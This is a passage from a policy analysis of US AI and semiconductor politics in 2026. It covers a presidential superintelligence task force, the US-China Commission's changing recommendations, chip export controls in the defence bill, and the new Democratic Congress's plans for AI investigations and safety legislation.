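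- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office.

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Their job is to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to consult consumers, religious groups, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

This is a stronger central structure than the government had before, and a mobilisation would need one. The Commission put nobody in charge of its proposed programme. Clayton has access to intelligence about China, and Michael oversees the Pentagon's AI work. Ferguson's agency enforces antitrust law, which could matter if the government ever wanted companies to pool their computing power. But none of the four runs the Energy Department, which has the laboratories and Genesis. The group also has to consult religious organisations, and it seems quite unlike the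 office from which General Groves ran the Manhattan Project. The group's mandate is to coordinate agencies, and the announcement doesn't include building or buying AGI among its tasks.

The task force has 120 days to report. If that period began with the announcement, its report is due on about 1 February 2027, a day after the Pentagon committee's. One report will cover AGI and the other "Super Intelligence", and readers will have to work out how much the two subjects overlap.

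### The Commission moves on

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's leading recommendation changed from an AGI programme to a new agency of "economic statecraft", the first of the 28 proposals in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025). The agency would bring together the offices that run export controls and sanctions, which are now spread across the Commerce, Treasury, State and Defense departments, and would report to a cabinet member or to the president. The commissioners proposed it because, they said, China and Russia keep getting round American controls while the responsible offices work separately. They left Congress to decide where to place the agency.

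The commissioners still wanted a race, but in quantum computing rather than AGI. They asked Congress to adopt a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, meaning that the United States should be first to gain a useful advantage from quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines.

| | AGI, 2024 | Quantum computing, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Better than people at every cognitive task | An advantage in code-breaking and encryption, drug discovery and materials science |
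| Deadline | None | 2030 |
| Money | Funding, no sum | "Significant funding", no sum |
| New institution | None named | A software engineering institute |
| Claim about China | None in the text | Presumes that China is racing and probably hiding its best work |

The presumption about China is still not evidence, but the commissioners explained that they made it because a quantum computer able to break today's encryption could do irreversible damage. They also told readers that it was a presumption, which Helberg did not do when he said that China was racing towards AGI.

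Other recommendations in the 2025 list call for powers close to those in the AGI proposal. The commissioners wanted Congress to expand "industrial mobilization authorities", create a public body to finance domestic industry, and commit to multiyear purchases of products made with biotechnology. They still supported mobilisation, but for factories, supply chains and biology, where the government can say what it wants to buy.

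AGI may still have been on the list. The eighth proposal is in a classified annex. In the public version, the commission says only that it concerns advanced technology competition between the United States and China, which could mean AGI, chips, satellites or something else. Commissioners would have good reason to classify a proposal for a secret AGI programme, but also one that drew on a secret source, for example in a Chinese chip factory.

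By August 2026 the Commission's vice chair, Michael Kuiken, had a different priority. He told Reuters that Congress should write a national data strategy and treat data as an economic asset, and called this "our most important recommendation", according to the Chinese news site Guancha. Commission researchers had just reported that American developers had largely used up the open internet, while China was collecting factory and business data that nobody can copy from a website. The researchers saw this data as an advantage for China in training robots and self-driving cars.

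The annual report of November 2026 contains 30 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners marked as the most important. Radio Free Asia, whose funding the Commission had asked Congress to restore a year earlier, summarised the main ones on technology:

- **Open-weight models.** Chinese models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit before anyone used them in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. Suppliers would also have to disclose more about where a model came from.
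- **Chips.** Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale doesn't use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. This covers advanced wafers, fast memory and packaging, the step in which a factory joins the processor and memory together.
- **Data.** An "American Data Initiative" would organise the government's data. Data brokers would need people's consent to sell their information, and could not send sensitive data to anyone under Chinese jurisdiction even with consent.

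Like the DX rating before it, the chip proposal sets which buyers are served first. Suppose a factory can package 100 processors a month, and the Pentagon wants 20, American companies want 90 and Chinese companies want 30. If the Pentagon's order has a DX rating, it gets its 20 and everyone else competes for the remaining 80. Under the chip proposal's certification rule, the Chinese orders have to wait, but the Pentagon still competes with American companies for the 100. The DX rating therefore helps a government programme, while the certification rule helps American industry as a whole, and in practice mostly the large technology companies.

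AGI no longer seems to lead the advice of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Radio Free Asia's short news report on the Commission's 30 recommendations did not mention AGI, though the term may still appear in them. The Commission has not renounced the idea, since its staff were still using the 2024 definition in March 2026. The AI chapter of its new report is labelled "Part One", so a second part will presumably follow.

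The Commission's membership had also changed. Helberg left in 2024, and Randall Schriver is now chair. Helberg's departure could help explain why the proposal faded if he was its main advocate, but nobody has shown that he was. He has since had a chance to pursue his ideas at the State Department, where his best-known initiative is Pax Silica, an agreement to secure the supply chains behind AI. Japan, South Korea, Britain and others have joined since December 2025. The agreement covers minerals, chips and factories, so it would be useful to an AGI programme, but it does not establish one.

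### Chips in the defence bill

Congress spent the last weeks of 2026 arguing about chips, which the administration's decisions had made an urgent subject. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is more than Huawei's planned output of its latest AI chips for all of 2026.

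None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China. Still, the approvals are hard to reconcile with a race to AGI.

The politics changed in the autumn, when The New York Times reported on Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company already accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips abroad. The rule followed criticism from members of Congress and Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to UA.News. On 23 November Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed.

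Members of both parties, including the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted to go further and put chip controls in the defence authorisation bill for 2027. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that this bill carries a great deal of China policy because it is one of the few that Congress passes every year. Lau and colleagues' list of candidates includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, and the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way of reporting their location. Congress had not passed the defence bill by early December.

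Some of this matches the Commission's 2025 recommendation for tracking technology on advanced chips, but members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, six months before the Commission published its list. The certification rule that the Commission proposed in 2026 resembles the GAIN AI Act, a plan to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. The Senate approved that plan in its 2025 defence bill, but negotiators then dropped it. The Commission's backing can help a bill, but its influence is very hard to measure because both ideas had already reached Congress.

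Members of Congress were moving away from the Commission's advice on remote access. In 2025 the Commission had suggested letting Chinese customers rent some advanced chips through the cloud instead of buying them, with identity checks. It meant chips that were legal to export, so Congress could ban remote access to the most advanced chips and still allow customers to rent the rest. But few members wanted to defend renting after the Megaspeed reports.

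The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee want the government to encourage a very different kind of AI from the Commission's. In their joint report on Chinese open-weight models, they found that the United States has no open-weight model to compete with China's at the price customers want, and they put "Build the American Alternative" first among their groups of recommendations. A successful American alternative would be cheap and available for anyone to download, whereas a successful Manhattan Project would be expensive and secret.

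### What the new majorities have promised

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. When the new Congress meets in January, they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats have mostly promised investigations. Incoming committee leaders want to question AI companies, Nvidia and the officials who approved chip exports, and to investigate the industry's ties to the White House. Senator Ed Markey predicted a great many subpoenas.

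Democrats have reason to think voters care about AI. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But the party has not decided how to organise its work on AI. Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, while some future committee chairs are lobbying against one because it would take over subjects their committees handle. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept his post as Democratic leader by defeating Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee on AI.

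Schumer also led the bipartisan group of senators that in 2024 called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation. As majority leader he could bring a large spending bill to the floor. So far he has promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia, and the party's most prominent plans have not included the $32 billion.

The bills that are furthest along deal with safety. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is revising the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force. Politico reported that her version would require companies to disclose more safety incidents. It would also add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A new caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties plans to help write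 AI laws and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

If Trahan's bill passed, the government would learn how fast AI research is accelerating. METR could find this out at Anthropic only with the company's permission. The information would be some of the evidence the Commission did not provide in 2024. To pass the bill, Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a vote, and Trump could then veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, 11 more than the Democrats have, and up to 290 in the House.
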